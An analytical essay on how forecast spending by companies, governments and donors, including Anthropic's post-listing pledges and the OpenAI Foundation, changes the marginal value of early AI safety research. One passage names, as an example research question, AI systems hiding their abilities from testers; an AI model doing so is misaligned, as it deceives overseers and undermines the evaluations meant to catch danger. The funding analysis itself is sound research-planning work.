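# How the expected investment by others affects the value of AI safety research

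## What the question is and the terms needed to answer it

A researcher who wants to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence has to decide whether to start on a problem now or leave it to others. AI companies, governments and large donors may well pay for the same work later, with more people, better tools and a better understanding of the systems that need fixing. Early work may add little if they do, but a great deal if they don't or if they start too late. Its value therefore depends partly on what others will spend, which both researchers and donors choosing between grants need to forecast.

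AI safety research is scientific and technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Examples are methods for training systems to behave as their developers intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, and monitoring those that may not be trustworthy.

A common rule for choosing among problems favours those that few others work on. The rule is mainly associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They usually state it as part of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework.

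### The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework

According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a grant-research project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, developed a quantitative version, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted. This version has three factors, each with its own unit.

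| Factor | In plain words | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (or scale) | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability (or solvability) | How much of the problem would a proportional increase in resources solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How large a proportional increase is one more person or dollar? | % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar |

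Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. This is the *marginal value* of work on the problem, or the good done by one extra unit of work, given all the work that others do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends $100 million a year on a problem, and that solving all of it would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each 1% solved. Suppose also that a 1% rise in spending would solve 0.05% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% rise, so it does 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units of good. If the world already spent ten times as much, $1 billion a year, an extra $1 million would be only a 0.1% rise. With importance and tractability unchanged, it would do 0.05 units of good, a tenth as much.

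If total resources *r* solve a fraction *p*(*r*) of the problem, and solving all of it would do an amount of good *I*, then the marginal value of resources is *I* × *p*′(*r*), where *p*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at *r*. In the framework, this slope is the product of tractability, *r* × *p*′(*r*), and neglectedness, 1/*r*. Tractability stays the same as *r* grows only if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total resources solves the same additional fraction of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that this pattern is the most likely because people take the best opportunities first and leave harder ones for those who come later.

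The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give the neglectedness factor too much weight, with very little justification. 80,000 Hours' own *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) held that more neglected causes should be more effective, all else equal, but left open how much weight to give neglectedness. A problem can also lack funding for a good reason. For example, 80,000 Hours says few institutes work on the causes of ageing partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

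People also use the word "neglectedness" in at least three ways. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* entry defines it as the amount of resources currently allocated to a problem, though a problem is more neglected when that amount is smaller. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* reports a usage in which it means the good that one additional person would do, which is the result of the whole calculation rather than an input to it. Some people also call a problem neglected because they doubt that anyone will solve it. In reply to Rockwell (2023), *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Eli Rose, who worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the word should refer to resources and that the chance of success belongs under tractability. That usage is clearer, so neglectedness here means how few resources go to a problem. Publicity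 doesn't count as a resource. Carl Shulman remarked in the same discussion that AI safety had always had far more media coverage than people doing something about it.

### Marginal, average and counterfactual value

The average value of work on a problem is all the good done so far divided by all the resources spent. It can be high while the marginal value is low. Mass immunisation of children is one of the most effective things anyone has done for global health, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours rates it as less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor. Whether a researcher should join a field likewise depends on the marginal value of work there, not on how much the field has achieved per dollar so far.

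*Counterfactual value* is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. Suppose a researcher can finish a method for detecting hidden faults in AI systems by 2028, and a company would otherwise produce an equally good method in 2031. The value of the researcher's method depends on the *deadline*, the date by which a solution must exist to prevent the harm. If the deadline is 2035, the company's method would have arrived in time anyway, and the researcher has brought it forward by three years (which may have some value, since others can build on it sooner). If the deadline is 2030, only the researcher's method would exist in time, so it gets full credit for preventing the harm. Nobody knows the deadline, so the estimate must weight these outcomes by their probability. If there is a 20% chance that the deadline falls between the two completion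 dates, the work has about a fifth of the value it would have if no one else were ever going to do it.

Marginal and counterfactual value are the same unless one person's work changes what others do. The company might drop its project after hearing about the researcher's, which is *crowding out*, a fall in others' spending caused by one's own. Or it might double its team because of the researcher's early results, which is *crowding in*.

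### Why this year's spending is the wrong number

People who apply the framework usually set *r* to this year's budget because they can look it up, though the algebra above doesn't require this. It causes little error for a problem that does its harm within a year or two. For a long-term problem, the two factors cover different periods, because importance includes harm over decades or centuries while neglectedness includes only one year of spending.

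Suppose parents can either pay for their daughter's university education or save the money for the education of a distant descendant. They are certain the descendant will exist, and they think she matters exactly as much as their daughter. The daughter already gets plenty of support from them, while nobody is doing anything for the descendant. If we count only present resources, the descendant is far more neglected, and the parents ought to save the money for her.

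This is clearly bad reasoning, because the descendant will have parents of her own, who will presumably do their best for her as well. To learn how neglected her education is, the family has to count the help she will have received by the time she needs it. This is true even though the example stipulates that both women matter equally. Early help for the descendant isn't always wasted, though, because some things have to be done before her parents or even her grandparents are born, and no later relative can do those.

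One might answer that all this is obvious, and that people who quote present spending on long-term risks only mean to give a rough idea. Perhaps so, but the omission pushes in the same direction each time, towards making long-term problems look more neglected than they are. (It does less damage to comparisons between two long-term problems, where it distorts the ranking only if one of them will attract much more money than the other.)

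The error can be large. Suppose two problems each receive $50 million this year and have a deadline twenty years away. If spending on one stays flat, it will have received $1 billion by then. If spending on the other doubles every five years, it will have received about $5 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is then worth five times as much on the first problem, other things equal. The choice of year can also change how problems rank. 80,000 Hours gives a problem 6 points for neglectedness if annual spending is $100 million and 2 points if it is $10 billion, so the score of a field growing from the first level to the second can differ by 4 points depending on which year's spending is used. The charity regards a 4-point gap in total score as grounds for reasonable confidence that one problem is better to work on than another.

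The charity warns that an assessor must define the problem in the same way when scoring scale and neglectedness, and says it has no general method for problems that will receive much more effort in future. It advises avoiding extreme scores and considering how resources are likely to change. Another option is to compare harm per year with spending per year, but that works only if both stay roughly constant, which is unlikely for either with AI. The chance of a catastrophe may be tiny this year but much higher over the century.

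A better value for *r* in the formula is *total expected investment*, which is all past, present and future work on the problem up to the deadline. It needs a *relevance weighting*, which counts each unit of others' work only to the extent that it helps with the problem. Biomedical research in general has probably done more to slow ageing than the small field devoted to ageing has, but a dollar spent on it is less targeted at ageing, so it should count for less than a dollar. Almost any research project looks neglected if its author describes it narrowly enough, and the weighting corrects for this by including the work of people who are developing substitutes for the author's exact technique.

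Better accounting can't remove one objection to all this, which is that present work may *cause* future work. If the parents in the example start a family custom in which each generation pays for the schooling of the next, then the support that reaches the descendant a century later is partly their doing. It would be a mistake to treat that support as a reason why their own effort was unnecessary. They then need to consider the effect of starting a lasting rise in spending more than the effect of a single sum, and we can't tell from a total of future resources, however carefully compiled, how much of it would have come anyway.

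### Two opposed conclusions from the same forecast

A researcher who expects heavy investment in AI safety might conclude that early work is mostly redundant. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later, resources spent now have other uses, and he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act. Hanson was speaking three years before ChatGPT came out, so his view of the timing may be out of date, but the structure of the argument is not. The philosopher Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, likewise writes that one way an early effort can lose its value is that mainstream AI research might have done the work anyway.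 (Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.) The argument holds only if the money arrives before the deadline, goes to the right problems, and can achieve late what a smaller effort could have achieved early.

The other conclusion is that expected investment makes early work influential. A small group that clarifies a problem, sets the standards for evidence and trains the first researchers may affect how later funders use far larger sums. Making $10 billion of later research 1% more effective is equivalent to adding $100 million to it, compared with $1 million for the same improvement to $100 million of research. How much extra safety the larger figure produces depends on how fast returns diminish. Early work may also attract money that would not otherwise have come, and Ord accepts that some early research is worth doing because it gives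 the subject enough academic standing to attract others. This argument holds only if later funders notice the early work and it points them in a good direction, since a field can also inherit its founders' mistakes.

Expected investment may also come too late for some risks. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* entry points out that only people working now can act on near-term risks, while others can address later risks later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues for earlier work partly because he expects more people to work on these risks in future. On this view, a forecast of heavy spending in the 2040s is no reason to neglect a danger that could arrive in the 2030s.

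People on both sides can accept the same forecast of total spending. They part over whether late money can do what early work would have done, and the answer may well differ from one project to the next. For someone with a particular project in mind, the judgement therefore runs in this order:

1. Estimate what others spend now and will spend before the deadline.
2. Work out which research that money will pay for, since a large total may still leave the project's own problem almost untouched.
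3. Calculate the value of an extra unit of research, given the relevance-weighted total.
4. Adjust for the ways in which other funders and researchers will respond.
5. Decide whether to do the work now or later.
6. Check the result against past risks, including those for which people expected money that never came.

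## Estimating how much others spend now and will spend before the deadline

Nobody tracks total spending on AI safety. The people who work on it are spread across charities, universities, companies and government bodies, many of which publish no separate figure for safety. An estimate of the total has to combine headcounts, grant figures and guesses, then project them forward to an unknown deadline. It can easily be wrong by a factor of two for the present year and by a factor of ten for the next decade. Even so, a rough estimate is often enough, and a careful assessor can avoid some of the largest errors.

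### Counting the work that others do now

For the most complete headcount, from September 2025, the compiler listed about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and nearly 50 that do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. He or she estimated the staff of each organisation in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), which added up to about 600 for technical work and 500 for non-technical work. The same person's count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

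The figures for individual organisations are rough. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then estimated each number by intuition. Readers soon found mistakes. One organisation was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was listed with 10 people, but a member of its staff counted about 18. Perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for a Cambridge institute worked on the risks of advanced AI.

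A bigger problem is who the list leaves out. It covers organisations with a visible focus on AI safety, so it omits academics who do similar work under another name, many Chinese research groups, and company engineers who spend part of their time on safety. One reader noticed that the compiler's figures for past years had risen between the two editions, and inferred that the true present figure might be 50–100% higher than the estimate, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. The compiler attributed part of the increase to the newer edition's method, which gives every organisation its 2025 size from the year it was founded. This inflates the figures for early years but isn't evidence that the present figure is too low.

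The entries for companies and governments are the least reliable. The list has 90 technical safety researchers at companies, with 40 at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It also has 75 people (50 technical and 25 on governance) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Another 50 are at the European AI Office and 10 at the equivalent American centre. One reader thought that DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people. The list probably undercounts Anthropic by much more now. The company has 5,300 employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. If only 5% of them worked mainly on safety, that would be 265 people.

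The most useful figure for money is a rough estimate from 2026, made some time before Anthropic listed its shares that November. It puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and $400 million from everyone else. By the same estimate, the total grows about 1.6-fold a year. Because three quarters of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, a change of mind there would matter more than anything the other donors do.

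The headcount and the spending figure are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each full-time worker, including overheads, the 1,100 people in the 2025 count would cost $275 million, while $1.6 billion would pay for 6,400. Some of the gap must be real growth between 2025 and 2026. Some may be computing power, multi-year grants that donors record in a single year, or training programmes whose students aren't on any staff list. Some is probably people the headcount missed. An assessor should be wary of switching between dollars and people partway through an estimate.

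The $1.6 billion also excludes what companies and governments spend on their own staff. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps research relevant to AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. Outsiders can only guess at the cost. If pay and computing came to $1 million per researcher, the 90 company researchers in the headcount would add only $90 million a year, but if the true number were 500, they would add $500 million, enough to change the estimate substantially. Total spending in 2026 is therefore perhaps $2 billion, with a range from $1.6 billion to about $3 billion, and much of the uncertainty is about what a handful of companies spend.

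### Weighting other people's work by its relevance

This counts only people whose job is AI safety. Many more do research that may help with it, though that isn't their aim. For example, engineers want image-recognition systems that can handle noisy pictures, and doctors want to know why a diagnostic system gave the answer it did. Universities and companies fund such work whether or not it helps with safety. The relevance weighting counts part of this work toward the total, but it is hard to say how large that part should be.

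An estimate from 2020 shows one way to do it. It begins with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, between 84,000 and 103,000, and multiplies this by the share of their work that bears on the long-term problem of controlling AI systems far more advanced than present ones:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and *S* is the share aimed at making present systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capability work that also makes present systems safer. *SL* is the fraction of safety work on present systems that also helps with the long-term problem. The last step cuts the result by 80%, on the assumption that researchers who aren't aiming at the long-term problem contribute a fifth as much to it as those who are.

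Suppose, with made-up inputs, that there are 90,000 academics and that *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.45% + 0.2% = 0.65%, or 585 people. After the 80% cut they count as 117, a modest addition to a field of 600 dedicated technical researchers. But *SL* multiplies both terms, so the academic contribution is proportional to it. If *SL* were 50%, the academics would count as 585, and the technical field would nearly double. Someone who thinks that nothing learned from present systems will apply to advanced ones should set *SL* at zero, which removes academia from the estimate.

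The person who made the estimate concluded that academics contributed at least on the same order as the dedicated field, and was confident that the contribution was notable but unsure of its size. Several safety researchers thought this too generous. One of them guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would mean that everyone else together adds 43% (30/70) to what the dedicated field does. Another reader couldn't say whether ignorance of the long-term risk makes a researcher's work on a relevant topic 10% or 98% less useful. Using those figures instead of the 80% cut would reduce the 585 academics to 527 or 12.

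Counting papers by subject can also overstate how much useful work others are doing. Research on explaining the decisions of AI systems has grown quickly, and the papers' titles can make it look like research on the inner workings of models. A reader who helped bring AI systems into hospital radiology departments judged that over 90% of it had very little value for understanding how the systems actually work. By that estimate, a count of the papers would overstate the useful work by a factor of ten or more.

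The 2020 estimate is old for this field, and *SL* may well be higher now, because researchers can experiment on systems much closer to the ones people worry about. That is a reason to redo the estimate, separately for each project. The weight that suits a method for detecting faults in chatbots would be far too high for mathematical work on the reasoning of ideal agents, because almost no one does that work for commercial reasons. Weights also don't simply add up across the parts of a problem. Heavy spending on one part largely makes up for neglect of another if the two are substitutes, but not if both are necessary.

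80,000 Hours usually uses a simpler method. It counts only the people working directly on a problem and accounts for indirect effort in the tractability factor, because doubling the direct workers' budget makes little difference if outsiders already do most of the useful work. Applied consistently, this should give roughly the same answer as a weighted total. However, an assessor who includes indirect effort in the total and also lowers tractability because of it counts the same work against the problem twice.

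Assessors also often forget 80,000 Hours' warning to keep to one definition of the problem. They use a broad definition when judging its importance but a narrow one when counting the money spent on it. People who say that companies pour hundreds of billions of dollars into AI while hardly anyone works on AI safety tend to do this. They include accidents, misuse and unreliable products among the harms, but count only technical researchers who worry about catastrophes and share a particular outlook as working on safety. This leaves out regulators and most engineers who work on reliability.

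Suppose AI could do 100 units of harm in total, 40 of them through systems that escape human control. Suppose also that the world spends $4 billion a year on preventing harm from AI, including $1.6 billion on preventing loss of control. There are then 25 units of harm for each $1 billion of annual spending, whether the problem is defined broadly as all harm from AI or narrowly as loss of control. An assessor who divides the broad harm by the narrow budget gets 62.5, which makes an extra dollar look two and a half times as valuable as it is.

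### Adding up the years to a deadline

If others spend *B* this year and the budget grows by a factor *g* each year, then the total over *n* years, this one included, is:

*B* × (*g*ⁿ − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1)

With no growth, the total is *n* × *B*. The table starts from the $1.6 billion of philanthropy in 2026 and adds up the yearly budgets through 2028, 2030 and 2035. The growth rate in the middle row is close to the 21% a year at which the technical headcount grew, and the bottom row uses the recent growth rate of philanthropic money.

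| Growth in yearly spending | Total to end of 2028 | Total to end of 2030 | Total to end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| 20% a year | $5.8 billion | $12 billion | $42 billion |
| 60% a year | $8.3 billion | $25 billion | $291 billion |

The growth rate has little effect on the total for a 2028 deadline, where the highest total is less than twice the lowest, but it largely determines the total for a 2035 deadline, where the highest is 18 times the lowest. An assessor who expects a near deadline can therefore concentrate on counting present work accurately, while one who expects a distant deadline should focus more on estimating growth.

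Rapid growth also puts most of the spending near the end. In the bottom row, the last two years before the 2035 deadline account for about $179 billion of the $291 billion. If the deadline turned out to be the end of 2033, the field would have received only $112 billion. Rapid growth also means that past spending is small. If a budget that is now $1.6 billion had always grown 1.6-fold a year, spending in all the years before 2026 would total less than $2.7 billion. Leaving out past spending therefore changes little except for the 2028 deadline.

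In the bottom row, philanthropists give $110 billion to AI safety in 2035 alone, which is more than a sixth of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity of every kind in 2025. That seems very unlikely if the money has to come from ordinary donors, but less so if a few AI companies become worth many trillions of dollars and their owners give much of that wealth away. Estimating the growth rate therefore depends partly on forecasting the share prices of AI companies.

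A model fitted to the 2022 headcount predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, but the first version of the 2025 count found 620, so the forecast was 22% too low after only three years. The 21% growth rate is probably too low as well, because the list uses each organisation's present size for every year since it started, which makes the early field look bigger than it was. Taken at face value, the two headcounts of 300 and 600 imply growth of 26% a year. The 2025 count stopped in September and so missed any organisations that appeared later that year, which may be why some readers thought growth was beginning to slow.

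When the deadline is uncertain, it is better to keep the total for each possible date separate, with its own probability, than to average them. If each of the three dates in the table were equally likely and spending grew by 60% a year, the average total would be $108 billion, but in two of the three cases the field would get $25 billion or less. The average mainly reflects the one case in which there is plenty of time and money.

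Some forecasters discount future spending to its present value, the amount donors would have to set aside today to pay for it all. The forecaster who made the $1.6 billion estimate calculated that about $7 billion would fund AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) arrives. This forecaster assumed that invested money doubles every year, which outpaces even spending that grows 1.6-fold a year. At a return of 10% a year, donors would need about $146 billion today to fund the same growth up to the end of 2035. Present values help donors plan budgets. To estimate how much research the world will have done by a certain date, it is safer to add up the spending without discounting it, and to adjust the total if salaries and computing prices change a lot.

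### Promised money that never arrived

The growth rates above come from money that donors gave or were about to give. Announcements can be less reliable, and two from 2022 and 2023 would have misled anyone who took them at face value.

The first was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the main donors to effective altruism. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. One commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay about the prospect of new money from AI companies, put the fund's total awards at only $150 million to $200 million. Several of the larger recipients were bioscience firms with no clear link to the movement. A forecaster who projected $175 million a year for ten years in the summer of 2022 would have added $1.75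 billion to the expected total, almost none of which came.

The collapse also affected grants that the fund had already paid. The bankruptcy estate could reclaim many of them, particularly money that recipients hadn't yet spent. Some organisations returned their grants voluntarily, and Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's best-known projects, paid money back as part of a settlement. So even past spending can turn out to be smaller than it looked, although this is rare and usually requires fraud.

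OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power, even though the company was thriving. In July 2023 it formed a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised share.

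In 2023, one could reasonably have treated this as the largest single commitment any company had made to long-term safety. But nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of the computing power the team received, and no one could compel the company to hand it over. The pledge was also for a fixed quantity, a fifth of the computing power secured by mid-2023, so it would have become a shrinking share of OpenAI's resources as the company grew, even if the company had kept its word.

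### The promises of the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a 26% stake in the company, which was worth around $130 billion at the time of Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. As WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) pointed out, the foundation gave no time frame, so a forecaster can't tell from the pledge alone how much of the money will arrive before a deadline.

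The foundation has since given a first instalment. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year, and at that rate the $25 billion would take 25 years. It is nevertheless an enormous increase on the $7.6 million that the nonprofit granted in 2024. That sum included $1 million for an AI safety fund, since disbanded, and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling very advanced AI. The nonprofit has changed size abruptly before, in the other direction. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. (An accounting professor whom WTOP News quoted warned that tax forms capture the nonprofit's activities poorly.)

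Most of the OpenAI Foundation's money will probably do little for AI safety research. Resilience, one of the three initial priority programmes listed on its website, covers the protection of young users and preparation for biological threats as well as model safety. The further $50 million announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026) went to 163 nonprofits for community services, the arts and local journalism, so its relevance weight is close to zero. If a third of the yearly $1 billion went to resilience and half of that were relevant, the foundation would add about $170 million a year, a tenth of what philanthropists already give. Both fractions are guesses, and the foundation could give much more once it has hired its staff.

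### The Anthropic pledges after the share listing

Anthropic's listing has produced by far the largest promises. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Two trading days later they stood at $87.64. The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

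*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces three separate streams of charitable money. In the table, all three are valued at the offer price and total about $248 billion.

| Stream | Value at $83 a share | What still stands between the promise and the money |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns and that holds 5% of its shares | about $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving any of it away |
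| Shares pledged by employees, plus Anthropic's matching gifts | about $66 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and many are likely to use charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $112 billion | The founders can withdraw it, and most of their shares are locked up for as long as a year |

The founders' pledge is the largest of the three and the least certain. In its share prospectus, Anthropic described it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. A forecaster who kept updating the pledge's value would also have roughly tripled this part of the total in eight months, although the founders had not promised more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion in March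 2026, when private investors valued the company at $380 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at nearly $80 billion in late October, and four weeks later it was $112 billion.

If these promises fail, it probably won't be for the same reason as FTX's. Anthropic has customers and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity team and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, no one could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares the way FTX's creditors reclaimed grants. The more ordinary danger is that donors will delay giving. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits a publication on charitable giving,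 likewise said that very rich people often give modestly at first, though he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through.

If the deadline is near, delaying a pledged donation is almost as bad as never making it. The founders sold about 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion. Another portion could be unlocked around May, but the rest may stay locked up until November 2027. If the deadline is the end of 2028, that leaves thirteen months to sell the remaining shares, choose recipients and transfer the money, and the recipients would then still have to hire people and do the research.

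It is also uncertain how much of this money will go to AI safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reported that the company fund, the founders' pledge and the employees' programme would together put roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares towards public purposes. These purposes are very broad. Anthropic's examples for its own fund were gifts to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out from AI. Before the listing, the person who made the $1.6 billion estimate guessed that 17% of the founders' holdings would go to good AI safety work, compared with the 80% the founders have pledged to charity of any kind. For the whole company, including staff and outside investors, the guess was about 7% of its value, which is $105 billion at the offer price. The same person called these quick guesses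 and asked readers not to rely on them.

Even so, they show how to turn a reported pledge into a forecast. A pledge of 80% worth $112 billion implies that the founders hold $140 billion, and 17% of that $140 billion is about $24 billion. If the founders have given a tenth of the $24 billion by the end of 2028, the pledge adds $2.4 billion to the total for that deadline, about half of what philanthropists would spend by then with no growth. If they have given three quarters by the end of 2035, it adds $18 billion and more than doubles the no-growth total. Adding the pledge to the row with 60% growth would count much of the same money twice, because donations on that scale would already have to come largely from AI wealth. The pledges are more useful as evidence for choosing between the rows.

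Nearly all of this money also depends on Anthropic's share price. The fund, the employees' gifts, the matching gifts and the founders' pledge consist of Anthropic shares, and the couple behind Coefficient Giving were early investors who have moved their stake into a nonprofit. If the shares lost three quarters of their value, the $18 billion would shrink to $4.5 billion, and the field's largest current funder might also have less to give. Because a single expected figure hides this risk, it is more useful to estimate one total for a world in which Anthropic keeps its value and another for a world in which it doesn't, and to ask whether the project is worth doing in both.

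## Working out which research companies, governments and donors will pay for

Even a good forecast of total spending doesn't show which questions will be funded. Suppose a researcher wants to study whether AI systems can hide their abilities from the people who test them, and expects others to spend $12 billion on AI safety by the end of 2030. She will be adding to $240 million of work if 2% of that goes to her question, but she may be almost the only person working on it if funders aren't interested. To apply the relevance weighting, she needs to know what each kind of funder gains by paying for research.

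### What companies gain from safety research

Companies have good reason to fix faults that their customers notice. If a chatbot ignores instructions or invents legal cases, people cancel their subscriptions, so its developer will pay for research on these faults whether or not anyone calls it safety research.

The incentive is weaker where the harm falls on everyone. Suppose an accident with an AI system could do $10 trillion of damage, and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. Its owners can't lose more than the company, so they bear at most a tenth of the damage. Research that costs $100 million and lowers the chance of the accident by 0.005 percentage points saves the world $500 million on average, but it saves the owners only $50 million. If they cared only about profit, they would turn it down. They would pay for it if it lowered the chance by 0.02 percentage points, because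 it would then save them $200 million on average. So a purely commercial company will pay for some prevention, but too little, and even less if its rivals can copy the results for free.

Animals are an extreme case, since they are never customers. Michael Dickens, who reviewed neglected AI work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put the share of AI safety resources that goes to animal welfare below 5%. (Some leading companies are nevertheless open to testing how their models treat animals.)

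It is also hard to persuade a company to fund research that might delay its product. Suppose a new testing method costs $5 million to develop and has a 10% chance of showing that a model needs three more months of work. If the model would earn $1 billion a month, the expected cost to the company is $305 million, nearly all of it from the delay. An independent check on the company could also cause a delay, and outsiders will trust it less if the company pays for it.

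Many people at AI companies care about these harms for their own sake, and they may well persuade their employers to spend more than profit alone would justify. But forecasters should be less confident that this extra spending will survive a price war or a change of management.

### What governments and large donors pay for

Governments answer to voters rather than customers, so they can in principle pay for what companies neglect. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to do this through a grant programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its 2025 call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gave priority to two questions about AI systems: how to stop them from endangering collective security even when they are trying to, and how to design them so that they don't try. Both questions concern harm to everyone, and the institute welcomed applicants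 who had never worked on alignment.

By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and its first 60 projects, or about £450,000 a project (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and Microsoft also supported the programme (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI said it contributed because no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026). An assessor who adds up company and government budgets separately will count OpenAI's contribution twice.

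The AI Safety Fund is a smaller joint effort that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023, partly to make independent evaluations of AI models possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its funding at just over $10 million, and the fund's latest round drew more than 100 proposals.

Philanthropists fund far more than either programme does, and Coefficient Giving largely decides what gets funded. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and its staff judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. In November 2025, only three people on its technical AI safety team investigated grants. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, so some good applications fail because no one has time to read them properly.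 These funding gaps may not last, because funders can hire more evaluators.

Other gaps last longer. Good Ventures, the private foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, can't legally fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. By early 2025 it had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and work on whether digital minds can be conscious. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It presumably recommends the best of what Good Ventures can't fund, so the average unfunded project is probably much less cost-effective.

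A few smaller grantmakers look for projects that the large ones leave out. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes one such grantmaker's plan, backed by a private donor, to fund theoretical work that might apply even to superintelligent systems, mostly in grants below $50,000. The grantmaker complains that huge sums go to prestigious projects that are easy to explain while many of the best cheap ones get nothing. A reader replied that a project's lack of funding is evidence that other grantmakers saw a problem with it. Grantmakers who ignore that evidence make worse grants than they expect, but if they all defer to one another, one person's mistake can keep a good project unfunded for years.

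### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a line of safety research that companies later adopted on a very large scale. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, who first wrote about RLHF in 2015, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, looked back at the results two months after ChatGPT came out. He never thought that RLHF depended on him. It was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", he wrote in the discussion below the post, and the commercial case for it grew stronger with time. He claimed that his work let researchers start earlier on harder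 problems, because they could learn more about how RLHF fails once someone had built it, and because several more ambitious methods used the same technical parts.

Christiano thought the most compelling objection to his work's impact was that he and his colleagues could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models, since most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's quality. That research seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected some of the follow-up methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

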